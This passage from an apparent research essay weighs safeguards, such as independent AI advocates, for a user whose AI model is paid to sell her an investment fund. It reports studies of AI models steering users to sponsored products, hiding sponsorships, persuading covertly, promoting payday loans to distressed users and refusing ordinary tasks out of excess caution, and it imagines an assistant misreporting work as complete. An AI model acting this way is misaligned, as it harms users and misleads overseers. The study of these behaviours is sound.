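One explanation is that the interviews miss coerced donors. Another is that coerced donors drop out before anyone has to refuse them. Doctors may turn a donor away during the medical tests, the donor may withdraw after talking to the assessor, or a family that is paying or threatening someone to donate may never apply because it knows about the interview. None of these cases would count as a refusal. The Illinois mortgage pilot also had most of its effect before anyone met a counsellor, so deterrence is plausible here, but the figures are not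 enough to confirm it.

The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) found weaknesses in its own safeguards and made changes after a trafficking case, according to its *2023/24 review*. It stopped accepting unsupported sworn statements as proof that donor and patient knew each other, and it made sure that assessors were trained to detect trafficking.

Timing is another weakness. Under the Human Tissue Authority's *The Independent Assessment process*, the interview takes place only after doctors have found the donor medically suitable, when the patient may already be counting on the donor. Hays and colleagues think the advocate should become involved late enough to test what the donor has understood and early enough to influence her decision, which usually means more than one conversation. They suggest a cooling-off period for a donor who is still torn.

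### A lawyer before the right to silence

American police must tell a suspect in custody that she may stay silent and have a lawyer, and they may question her only if she gives up these rights. They are called Miranda rights, after a 1966 Supreme Court case. In 2017 the California Legislature's *CA SB395* required anyone aged 15 or under to consult a lawyer before giving up these rights. Its *Senate Bill No. 203* (2020) extended the rule to 16- and 17-year-olds from January 2021.

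The child may speak to the lawyer in person, by telephone or by video. The California Department of Justice's *Mandatory Consultation with Counsel Prior to Custodial Interrogations of Youth Under 18* (2023) adds that the conversation must be private and unrecorded. Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and in many counties they run 24-hour hotlines for these calls.

The child cannot waive the consultation, but afterward she can still waive her rights and talk to the police, even if the lawyer objects. The legislature said the purpose was to help children understand their rights and the consequences of waiving them, although much of its reasoning concerned how easily police pressure can overwhelm a teenager. A short call may not remove that vulnerability, but it gives her a few minutes with someone who wants nothing from her, and she learns that staying silent is a normal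 choice.

A lawyer on a hotline can also give useful advice without knowing what the police suspect or what the child did. He can safely tell her to say nothing for now, because she can talk later but can't take back a confession. The solicitor in *Inche Noriah* had no equally safe advice to give, because sound advice depended on what else the widow owned.

If the police skip the call, a judge does not automatically exclude the child's statement but must consider the breach when deciding whether to admit it. The judge must also weigh a deliberate breach when deciding whether to believe the officer. California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for a law that excludes relevant evidence, and the first version of this law, in 2017, passed without one. A court therefore held in 2019 that judges could not use it to exclude a statement that federal law allowed. The 2020 version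 passed with the required majority. It makes an exception for questions necessary to protect life or property from an imminent threat.

Police can still avoid having to call a lawyer by questioning a child who is free to leave, because the rule covers only questioning in custody. Courts limit this gap by asking whether a reasonable person would have felt able to leave, taking the child's age into account. Officers also cannot avoid the rule by telling a teacher what to ask.

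### Relying on a parent

Other rules let a parent act as the protector. In England and Wales, police normally need an "appropriate adult", often a parent, in the room when they question someone under 18. A parent knows the child, comes quickly and costs nothing. But a parent may know no more law than the child, may be furious with them, and may believe that an innocent person has no reason to stay silent.

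In California, neither the child nor her parents can waive the consultation, according to the law firm Lozano Smith's *SB 203 Extends and Expands Protections to Juveniles Relating to Custodial Interrogations*. The California Department of Justice cites a 2018 case, *In re I.F.*, in which a father questioned his own child under an arrangement with the authorities. The court held that Miranda applied to his questions as it would have to a detective's. The child presumably trusted him more than any detective, which made him useful to the police. Maria's assistant is in a similar position. She trusts it because it knows her, and a seller is paying for the conversation.

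### What waiver rates can show

Counting how many children give up their rights with a lawyer, with a parent and alone would not show what effect the adults had. Police may be more likely to call parents when the child is young or the crime is serious, and age and seriousness could also affect the child's decision. Where consulting a lawyer is optional, a child who asks for one may have already decided to stay silent, in which case the lawyer did not cause her silence. An experiment could remove this problem by assigning an adult at random, but volunteers imagining an arrest do not feel what a frightened 14-year-old feels in a police station.

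California's two-stage law offers a better comparison. In 2021 the rule reached 16- and 17-year-olds, while younger children had already been under it for several years. The method from the Illinois study would give

effect = (change in waivers at ages 16–17) − (change in waivers at 15 and under)

The estimate would be misleading if police responded to the law by questioning fewer older teenagers. If officers stopped questioning those they expected to stay silent on a lawyer's advice, the waiver rate among the rest could stay high even though the law had protected many children. A researcher would therefore also have to estimate how many interrogations the law had prevented.

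The 2017 law required the governor to convene a panel of experts to study its effects and the right age limit. The 2020 law cancelled the panel and made the rule permanent. The legislature had good evidence that teenagers are vulnerable to pressure. That evidence is a reason to expect a call with a lawyer to help, but it doesn't measure how much the call helps.

### Which powers would help Maria

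| Protector | Who employs or pays | Power to stop the process | Timing | Can the person waive the meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US donor advocate | Usually the hospital | A veto in some programmes | During the evaluation, sometimes earlier or later | No |
| UK independent assessor | Often a hospital, though the HTA accredits | None alone; the HTA can refuse | After doctors find the donor suitable | No |
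| California lawyer | Usually the county's public defender | None; the child decides | Before questioning | No |

The British model would be excessive for a £20,000 investment. Three board members can reasonably spend time on an operation that nobody can reverse, but a regulator that approved individual fund purchases would need a huge staff and would take a decision about Maria's own money away from her. Giving the advocate a veto would also take that decision away from her. The donor survey suggests that advocates might use a veto against well-informed people who simply want to take a risk.

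The Californian combination suits her better. Maria could not skip the conversation, so the assistant would gain nothing by recommending that she opt out, and she could still invest afterwards. The advocate would also have a safe default, which is to tell her to wait. It would have to learn far more to tell her whether the fund was any good, but it could advise waiting before it had read the fund's terms, because a delay would normally do her savings little harm.

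British assessors of living organ donations interview both the donor and the recipient, and an AI advocate could likewise question the assistant as well as Maria. Organ donation also suggests a private exit, which here means that the advocate should pass on only Maria's yes or no. If the advocate also reported that she was bored with saving, or that she hated to overrule the assistant, the operator could use that remark to write a more persuasive prompt next month.

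## Experiments in which people hear a second adviser

Nobody has measured whether donor advocates or hotline lawyers lead people to better decisions. Experiments can address that kind of question more directly, because researchers can randomly assign who hears a second adviser and set tasks with a known right answer. Most of these experiments involve small sums and strangers, so we can learn more from them about how second advice works than about how much it would help Maria.

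### Admitting a conflict of interest

Requiring an adviser to disclose what he stands to gain is a simpler remedy than adding a second adviser. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using a jar of coins. Advisers gave clients an estimate of the jar's value, and clients earned more for accurate guesses, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). Advisers with a conflict of interest gained when the client guessed too high. Cain and colleagues found that clients who knew about the conflict still did not discount the advice enough, and that disclosure could make the advice more biased.

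Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined two reasons for this in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they say. For example, an adviser who wants the client to guess $25 and expects her to subtract $5 can say $30. If the client subtracts only $3, she guesses $27. Advisers may also feel that giving fair warning entitles them to pursue their own interests.

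In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would now hurt the adviser.

Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure has looked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Outside the laboratory, disclosure may restrain some advisers by exposing them to the public. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced doctors' prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But a line in Maria's prompt saying that the seller pays the operator would reach only Maria, not the public.

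### How a second opinion changes the first

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson repeated and extended the coin-jar study and concluded that compulsory or subsidised second opinions were likely to help. In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) then tested what happens when the first adviser knows that a second opinion is available.

Clients estimated how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. They saw only nine dots, and earned a $5 voucher if they came within 10 of the right answer, 301. The first adviser knew the answer, but earned $5 if the client's guess was up to 99 too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The second adviser could study the whole grid but wasn't told the answer, and earned $5 only if the client was right. Clients knew both advisers' incentives.

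In the first experiment, with 146 clients, first advisers who knew about the second adviser overstated the number of dots by an average of 173, compared with 105 for those who did not know of one. Clients still gained from the second opinion. 48% of clients with two advisers answered correctly, compared with 29% of those with one.

In the second experiment, some clients could buy the second opinion for $2. This option alone made first advisers less honest. They overstated the number by 112 dots when there was no second adviser, 173 when the client might buy a second opinion, and 183 when she was certain to get one free. About 71% of the clients with the option bought the second opinion. They answered correctly more often than those who declined, but after paying the $2 they were no better off.

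The third experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. An expert second adviser knew the right answer, while a poorly informed one saw the grid for ten seconds.

| Second opinion on offer | First adviser's average overstatement | Clients who bought it | Clients who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 50 cents | 70 dots | 79% | 80% |
| Expert, $3 | 115 dots | 48% | 46% |
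| Poorly informed, 50 cents | 142 dots | 53% | 16% |
| Poorly informed, $3 | 157 dots | 18% | 9% |

First advisers were most honest when the client could cheaply consult a second adviser able to expose them. They then overstated by 70 dots, compared with 112 to 120 dots for advisers working alone in the first two experiments, although these were different groups of people. A poorly informed second adviser seems to have given the first an excuse to overstate and done little to protect the client.

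Sah and Loewenstein think the extra bias is better explained by advisers using the second opinion as an excuse than by advisers trying to offset it, because the bias was greatest when the second opinion was too weak or too expensive to matter much. An AI assistant may not need an excuse, but a company could get a similar result by training it to maximise sales. If advocates were common, the assistant might learn to make bolder claims because they sell more.

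The prospect of repeat business restrained advisers in the fourth experiment, which had 632 pairs. When there was only one round, knowing about a second adviser raised the average overstatement from 46 dots to 70. When clients might return for more rounds, that knowledge made no significant difference. Maria's operator also wants to keep its customer, but it is less likely to lose her if she never learns that a fund was poor.

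Unlike Maria, who has two years of history with her adviser, these clients had none with theirs. Schwartz, Luce and Ariely (2011), in *Are consumers too trusting?*, found that people could see when a second opinion would be useful, but were more reluctant to seek one about their own provider than about somebody else's, partly because they wanted to keep the relationship pleasant, even against their own interests. In the dot experiments, too, clients who trusted the first adviser more were less likely to buy a second opinion. When advice is optional, the people who most need it therefore tend to go without it, as the studies of guarantors also suggested.

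### How far AI can move a choice

Human advisers do not always exploit clients when doing so would be profitable. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments on markets in which an expert knows more than the consumer about what the consumer needs. Only 15 to 20% of the human experts overcharged, despite strong incentives. They were much more honest than language models that had a self-interested goal or no explicit goal.

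In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the most relevant test of how a sales goal affects an AI system. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to receive from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", but the readers did not know this. When a search engine placed the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, the share was 26.8%, not a significant increase. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share was 61.2%.

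The comparison between the two chatbots shows that most of the effect came from what the AI wrote, and little from the chat format or the order of the books. Only 22% of readers who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any steering. When the researchers told one version to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 15% noticed any steering.

The readers could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so the persuaded readers valued their choices about as much as the others did. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and the experiment therefore measures influence more than harm. A fund whose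 seller pays commission may not be as good as other funds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. In others, people rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a chat. AI moved them 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours.

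Speed and volume seem to explain much of this advantage. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A human adviser with twenty minutes could be at the same disadvantage against Maria's assistant, which can answer every doubt at length. An AI advocate could match the assistant's pace, though Maria would have twice as much to read.

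In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a neutral assistant that did not adapt to the user was at least as persuasive as any tailored version, and participants deferred to the AI over experts. A human expert's contrary opinion may therefore not be enough to counter an assistant's influence. The results also suggest that users' trust in an assistant may matter more than the information it has about them.

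### Warnings without a second adviser

A warning costs less than an adviser, but the evidence on warnings is mixed. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, though a true fall of as much as 12 percentage points would also fit the data.

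*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports more success with a brief warning. Before a political conversation with an AI model, some of the 3,208 American participants read a few sentences explaining that such models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48%. Without it, views changed by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, so the warning prevented a few points of change at most. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect. One of the two studies included a choice of which charity should receive $100, but combined it with four opinion questions.

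By contrast, a warning had no detectable effect in *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI tried to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs. Participants who knew it would try to persuade them still lowered their belief by about 9 points. The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument.

The subject may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, where a reader who knows that evidence can be selective can withhold agreement. A conspiracy believer who hears strong evidence has less reason to resist it just because the AI wants to persuade her. Maria's case is like the political one because a truthful argument for the fund could leave out a cheaper alternative. A warning might make her suspicious of the argument, but she would not learn about the alternative from it.

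### Two AIs argue before a person

AI safety researchers have studied a more demanding arrangement, intended to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In "debate", which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person, called the judge, decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign the answer, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time.

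Consultancy is a fair model of Maria's situation, because her assistant may be arguing for a fund that was chosen on the basis of a payment. Debate adds an opposing AI, but that AI must disagree even when the first one is right.

Early results, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), depended on whether the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and a 2024 study found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation. Without that difference in access, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports another 2024 finding, that judges agreed more often with stronger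 consultants and became less accurate as a result. A more capable assistant with the wrong goal could therefore make a lone user's decisions worse.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people through an online panel, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

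A single confident adviser can also talk people out of a right answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in only 49% of them. For people with mainstream views, debate cut the share of sessions in which a right answer turned into a wrong one from 22.9% to 8.6%. The sceptics' final accuracy was also higher after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

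Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five set-ups, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific topics such as supersonic aircraft policy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy. These figures overstate the benefit of debate, because the judges in that group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing again would have produced about half of their improvement. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few people in each.

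Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further. Combining several judges' separate answers, with more weight given to confident judges, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%. This method could help a regulator that reviews funds, but not Maria, who is deciding alone.

Together, these experiments give decent evidence that hearing an opponent protects people from a single AI that argues for something false. They provide less evidence about whether it frees people from influence. The judges had no stake in the answer and no long relationship with either AI. Every question also had a correct answer, but whether Maria should put her savings in a fund depends partly on what she wants the money for. A loyal advocate could tell her that the assistant was right, while an opponent that must always argue against the fund would talk some people out of good investments.

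### A second AI that steps in

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI that intervenes during the conversation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them at ten points. For instance, it praised one hotel warmly and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a flat sentence. A separate AI model read each exchange. In two of the five groups, when that model detected manipulation, an animated dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the participant to think again.

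People went along with 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions without the dog, and 53.7% when they got a warning they could dismiss. Half of the unwarned group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible warnings. When people had to type a reply before continuing, they went along with 63.0% of the suggestions, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Two other groups learned about the tactics before the chat and went along with about 60%, which was not a statistically reliable drop from 71.7%.

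The warnings did not help people recognise manipulation, the main outcome the researchers had planned to measure. Most participants in every group flagged no manipulative messages. The people who resisted may simply have paused at the right moment. Each group had only 30 people, and nobody had to pay for a real trip, so the 18-point fall needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size. The dog also barked at about four messages per person that the script did not mark as manipulative, and people might learn to ignore it over months of daily use.

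The dog asked questions, but it did not know what the user wanted, look for better hotels or advise on which one to book. In another recent experiment, an AI system asked people what they wanted, but it worked for both sides of a deal. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the pairs, after the two people had agreed on terms, an AI system interviewed each of them in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

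The pairs adopted 87% of these proposals. They rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who kept their original deal. The proposals rarely changed the price, and mostly added terms that people had not thought of. A person may tell a private interviewer things that she would hide from the other side, such as a deadline that makes her eager to buy. The pairs may also have accepted the proposals out of deference, since other experiments found that people readily follow an AI system's advice.

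An advocate could use the same confidential interview and the same timing, since it would come in after the assistant had made its proposal but before Maria was bound by it. It could not adopt the same neutrality, because a system that must also satisfy the fund seller has a reason not to tell Maria to leave her money where it is.

### A trial of an advocate at the moment of consent

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI adviser that serves only the user at the moment another AI system asks for her consent. The closest is the *AI Watchdog* study, which tested a warning against scripted manipulation, but participants had nothing of their own at stake.

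*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) outlines a related trial that nobody has reported running. The trial would randomly assign real shoppers to an agent that serves the buyer, the same agent with instructions to sell, or a specialist sales model, and track purchases, returns and complaints. It would test the effect of replacing a disloyal assistant with a loyal one, whereas a trial of an advocate has to keep the disloyal assistant and add a second adviser.

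Participants could use an assistant for real errands for a month, so that some came to rely on it. Each would then receive £100 to keep or invest, and the assistant would recommend a fund. Some funds would suit the participant's stated goals, and others would charge too much. The finance experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly recorded whether people invested a bonus. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of six groups.

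| Before deciding, the participant gets | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The assistant's prompt alone | How many people accept good and bad offers without help |
| The prompt and a notice that the seller pays the operator | The effect of disclosure |
| The prompt and a few minutes with an AI that discusses something else | The effect of a pause |
| The prompt and an optional AI advocate | Who asks for help, and who does not |
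| The prompt and a compulsory AI advocate | The effect of loyal advice |
| The prompt and a compulsory human adviser | Whether a person does better than an AI system |

The third group matters because a pause alone might explain much of an advocate's effect. If people who chatted about the weather rejected as many bad funds as those who saw an advocate, a simple delay would work as well as an advocate.

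The trial would supply two of the numbers missing from the earlier cost-benefit rule, q and f. If a is the share of people who accept an offer without an advocate, and b the share who accept it with one, then the fraction of deals that advice stops is

(a − b) ÷ a

For bad funds this fraction is q, and for good funds it is f. The rule's worked example assumed that advice stops one bad deal in five and one good deal in twenty. If 60% of people accept without help, acceptance would have to fall to 48% for bad funds and to 57% for good ones. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is

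n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

That gives about 270 people per group for the bad funds and about 4,200 for the good ones. The harm an advocate does by discouraging good deals is therefore much harder to detect than the benefit of discouraging bad ones, and a small trial could easily make an overcautious advocate look harmless. Comparing just the first and fifth groups would take about 9,000 people, a large trial but comparable in size to the 6,923 people Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

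Measuring emancipation takes a different comparison. The researchers could offer two funds, A and B, that are equally good for the participant, and choose at random which one the assistant recommends. The assistant's influence is then

share choosing A when it recommends A − share choosing A when it recommends B

If 70% choose A in the first case and 30% in the second, the assistant's recommendation moves the choice by 40 percentage points. An advocate that helps people judge for themselves should reduce this effect. One that only explains the charges might not, because the charges are the same. The researchers should also vary which fund the advocate mentions first, to check that people have not started deferring to the advocate instead.

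The researchers should tell half of the assistants that an advocate will follow, since human advisers became more biased when they knew about a weak second opinion and less biased when they knew that an expert one was cheap to get. The operator's side should also be able to adjust its assistant to the advocate, as a real company would. After the trial, the researchers could reveal the payments and let participants change their minds, as Salvi and colleagues did with the books. Fewer participants should want to change their minds if the advocate worked.

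The trial could not reproduce a £20,000 decision because no ethics committee would let researchers steer people's life savings into bad funds. People may think harder when they could lose that much, with or without an advocate. Researchers could partly check this by varying the stake, say from £20 to £500, and seeing whether the advocate's effect grows or shrinks.

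## Tests of whether an AI adviser stays loyal and independent

A trial of AI advocates assumes that somebody can supply a loyal one. An advocate can be independent in some ways but not others. It might take no money from sellers but run on the same model as Maria's assistant, or run on a different model and still be misled by a web page. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes an April 2025 Stanford workshop where participants suggested independent "agent audits" and simulations to check whether an agent serves its user. An audit of Maria's advocate would need at least five parts.

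| Part of independence | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| Who pays | Change which fund pays the company behind the advocate, and see whether the advice changes |
| Who built the model | Run the same advocate on models from different developers, and compare the advice |
| Shared errors | Count how often the advocate repeats the requesting assistant's mistakes |
| Resistance to the other side | Let the seller rewrite its page, and see whether the advice changes |
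| Confidentiality | Find out who can read, or demand, the user's conversations with the advocate |

### Who pays

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 AI models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The assistant's instructions encouraged it to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at about half the price. The researchers chose sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

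Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the wide spread suggests that auditors need to test each model separately. Models also favoured sponsors more often when the user seemed well off (64%) than when she seemed poor (49%).

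Wu and colleagues then varied the commission and the user's wealth, and described each model's behaviour with a formula for the chance that it recommends the sponsored flight:

P = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂) ÷ w + γ × r × c₂)

c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₂ is the price of the sponsored one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. A high α means that the model favours sponsors whatever the details, a high β means that it takes account of how much the extra cost matters to the user, and a high γ means that it responds to the size of the commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. A legal cap on commissions might therefore do little, because the instruction to favour the seller would remain. But some models already chose the sponsor so often that a higher commission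 could hardly make them choose it more.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so an audit that looked only for lies would have passed every model. But on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, among the models least inclined to recommend sponsors, failed to do so 98% of the time.

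An adviser's wording can reveal that it favors a sponsor even when its facts are right. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. Their descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, and they gave more warnings about the alternatives. Outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Without a sales goal, the chatbot described both kinds of book in much the same way. An auditor could therefore compare how an advocate describes a fund when the fund pays it and when it does not.

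In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. An advocate could ask for such a table on Maria's behalf. But the models in this test could see both flights, whereas Maria's assistant decides which funds go into the table.

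A table also does little to help someone who should not buy any of the products. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 95.8% of theirs.

Maier and colleagues' first attempt at the flight test found sponsored recommendations in 4.7% of cases, whereas the original results implied about 65%. The AI model grading the answers had reached its output limit before giving a verdict, and the software recorded each answer as unclear. A regulator that made the same mistake could certify an advocate with a serious conflict of interest.

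An outside auditor also needs to know who is paying. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, companies currently aren't required to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so. Amazon, for instance, doesn't tell shoppers how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products and advertising relationships against the alternatives.

### Putting loyalty in the instructions

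If a model follows an instruction to favour a seller, it might also follow an instruction to be loyal to the user. Greenwood, who wants operators to promise specific loyal behaviour, tested this in *Loyal Agent Evals*. The evaluation gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a contract listing its duties to the user, a file with her spending limits, approved shops and preferences, and 47 invented scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Automatic checks tested for particular behaviour, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response matched what a loyal agent should do.

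The model offered the user a chance to confirm or correct in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all seven business responses.

These results provide very little evidence about conflicts of interest, because the check for payments from sellers applied to only three scenarios. The model passed all three, but a model that failed 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). An auditor would need about 300 relevant scenarios without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

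One of the three passes was also generous. A user asked for the best 65-inch television under $1,500, and a loyal agent was supposed to disclose any affiliate payments. The model recommended three televisions without a clear disclosure, yet it passed the conflict check and the judge gave it a bare pass. An earlier version of the software made passing even easier, because it recorded a pass whenever a scenario contained no sign of a payment. Greenwood corrected this in April 2026 and now marks such scenarios as not applicable.

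All seven failures came from excessive caution. The model refused to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic because it treated its authority as covering only purchases, and it refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. An advocate with this habit would be of little use to Maria. If it also told her to avoid anything unfamiliar, it would stop more good deals, which raises f in the cost-benefit rule.

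Greenwood acknowledges other limits. The scenarios do not represent ordinary use, and the evaluation tested a general model with a contract in its instructions, not a finished product. It did not cover long conversations or attempts to manipulate the agent. Greenwood did not measure how much the AI judge's scores vary between runs, and notes that the judge may share the weaknesses of the model it grades.

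### Who built the model

Most companies that might offer an advocate would rent a model from a large developer and write their own instructions for it. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that good instructions may not be enough. In one test, they told models to serve only the customer. Many models then recommended fewer sponsored flights, though often they still recommended some. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsors more, often above 90% of the time. A company that had written "serve only the user" into GPT-5.1's instructions could have sincerely advertised its advocate as loyal when it was not.

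Larger models favoured sponsors much less than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. An advocate that passed an audit would therefore need to be audited again when its maker switched to a larger model.

Models can also have preferences that nobody paid for. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models favour some information sources over others. These preferences can outweigh the sources' content and persist despite instructions to ignore them. If training gave an advocate a hidden preference for large fund companies over small ones, Maria might never hear about a good cheap fund from a small company.

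### Whether the advocate makes the same mistakes

A second adviser is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI models tend to share errors, especially when they have the same developer or architecture. Accurate models also share more errors than weak ones, even when they come from different companies. Choosing the best available model as the advocate could therefore make it more likely to repeat the mistakes of an equally good assistant.

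*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about law to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer. Taking a majority vote of AI advocates would therefore not reliably protect someone whose consent an AI system seeks.

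Different AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The paper cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may reflect events that would have surprised any forecaster, and the human figures come from other research. But the gap is large, and it remained when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

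A simple calculation gives an idea of what such correlations could do to an advocate. Suppose the assistant and the advocate each overlook a serious problem in a fraction e of cases, and the correlation between their errors is r. The chance that both overlook it is

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

If the assistant and the advocate each miss the problem in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both miss it in 1% of cases, so the advocate catches nine in ten of the assistant's errors. With a correlation of 0.2, both miss it in 2.8% of cases. With a correlation of 0.77, both miss it in 7.9%, and the advocate catches only about one in five of the assistant's errors. The last figure is only an illustration, because forecasting errors are a rough guide to how models would judge an investment fund.

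The discussion so far concerns honest mistakes, but Maria's assistant may also recommend a poor fund because its operator told it to. An advocate on the same model could still be useful then, if it has no such instruction. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots described sponsored and ordinary books the same way until the researchers gave them a sales goal. Using a different model therefore helps most with errors that come from training, while different ownership helps most with those that come from payment. If the operator had trained the sales goal into the model, an advocate built on that model could inherit the goal along with the ordinary mistakes.

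### What the advocate sees of the assistant's work

An advocate needs information from the assistant, including the funds it passed over. But the assistant's account of its own work may be wrong, and an advocate that trusts that account could copy the assistant's shortcuts.

Suppose the assistant is asked to compare ten funds but looks at only one, then reports that the comparison is complete. An advocate that reads this report might not check the other nine. To test for this, an auditor could give one group of advocates the assistant's full reasoning and another group only the raw facts (the fund's terms, the payment and the list of alternatives), then count how many funds each group checks.

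If the first group did worse, the advocate could ask Maria what the money is for and search for suitable options before reading the assistant's case for this fund. That order would also keep the assistant from choosing where the advocate begins.

### Whether the seller can manipulate it

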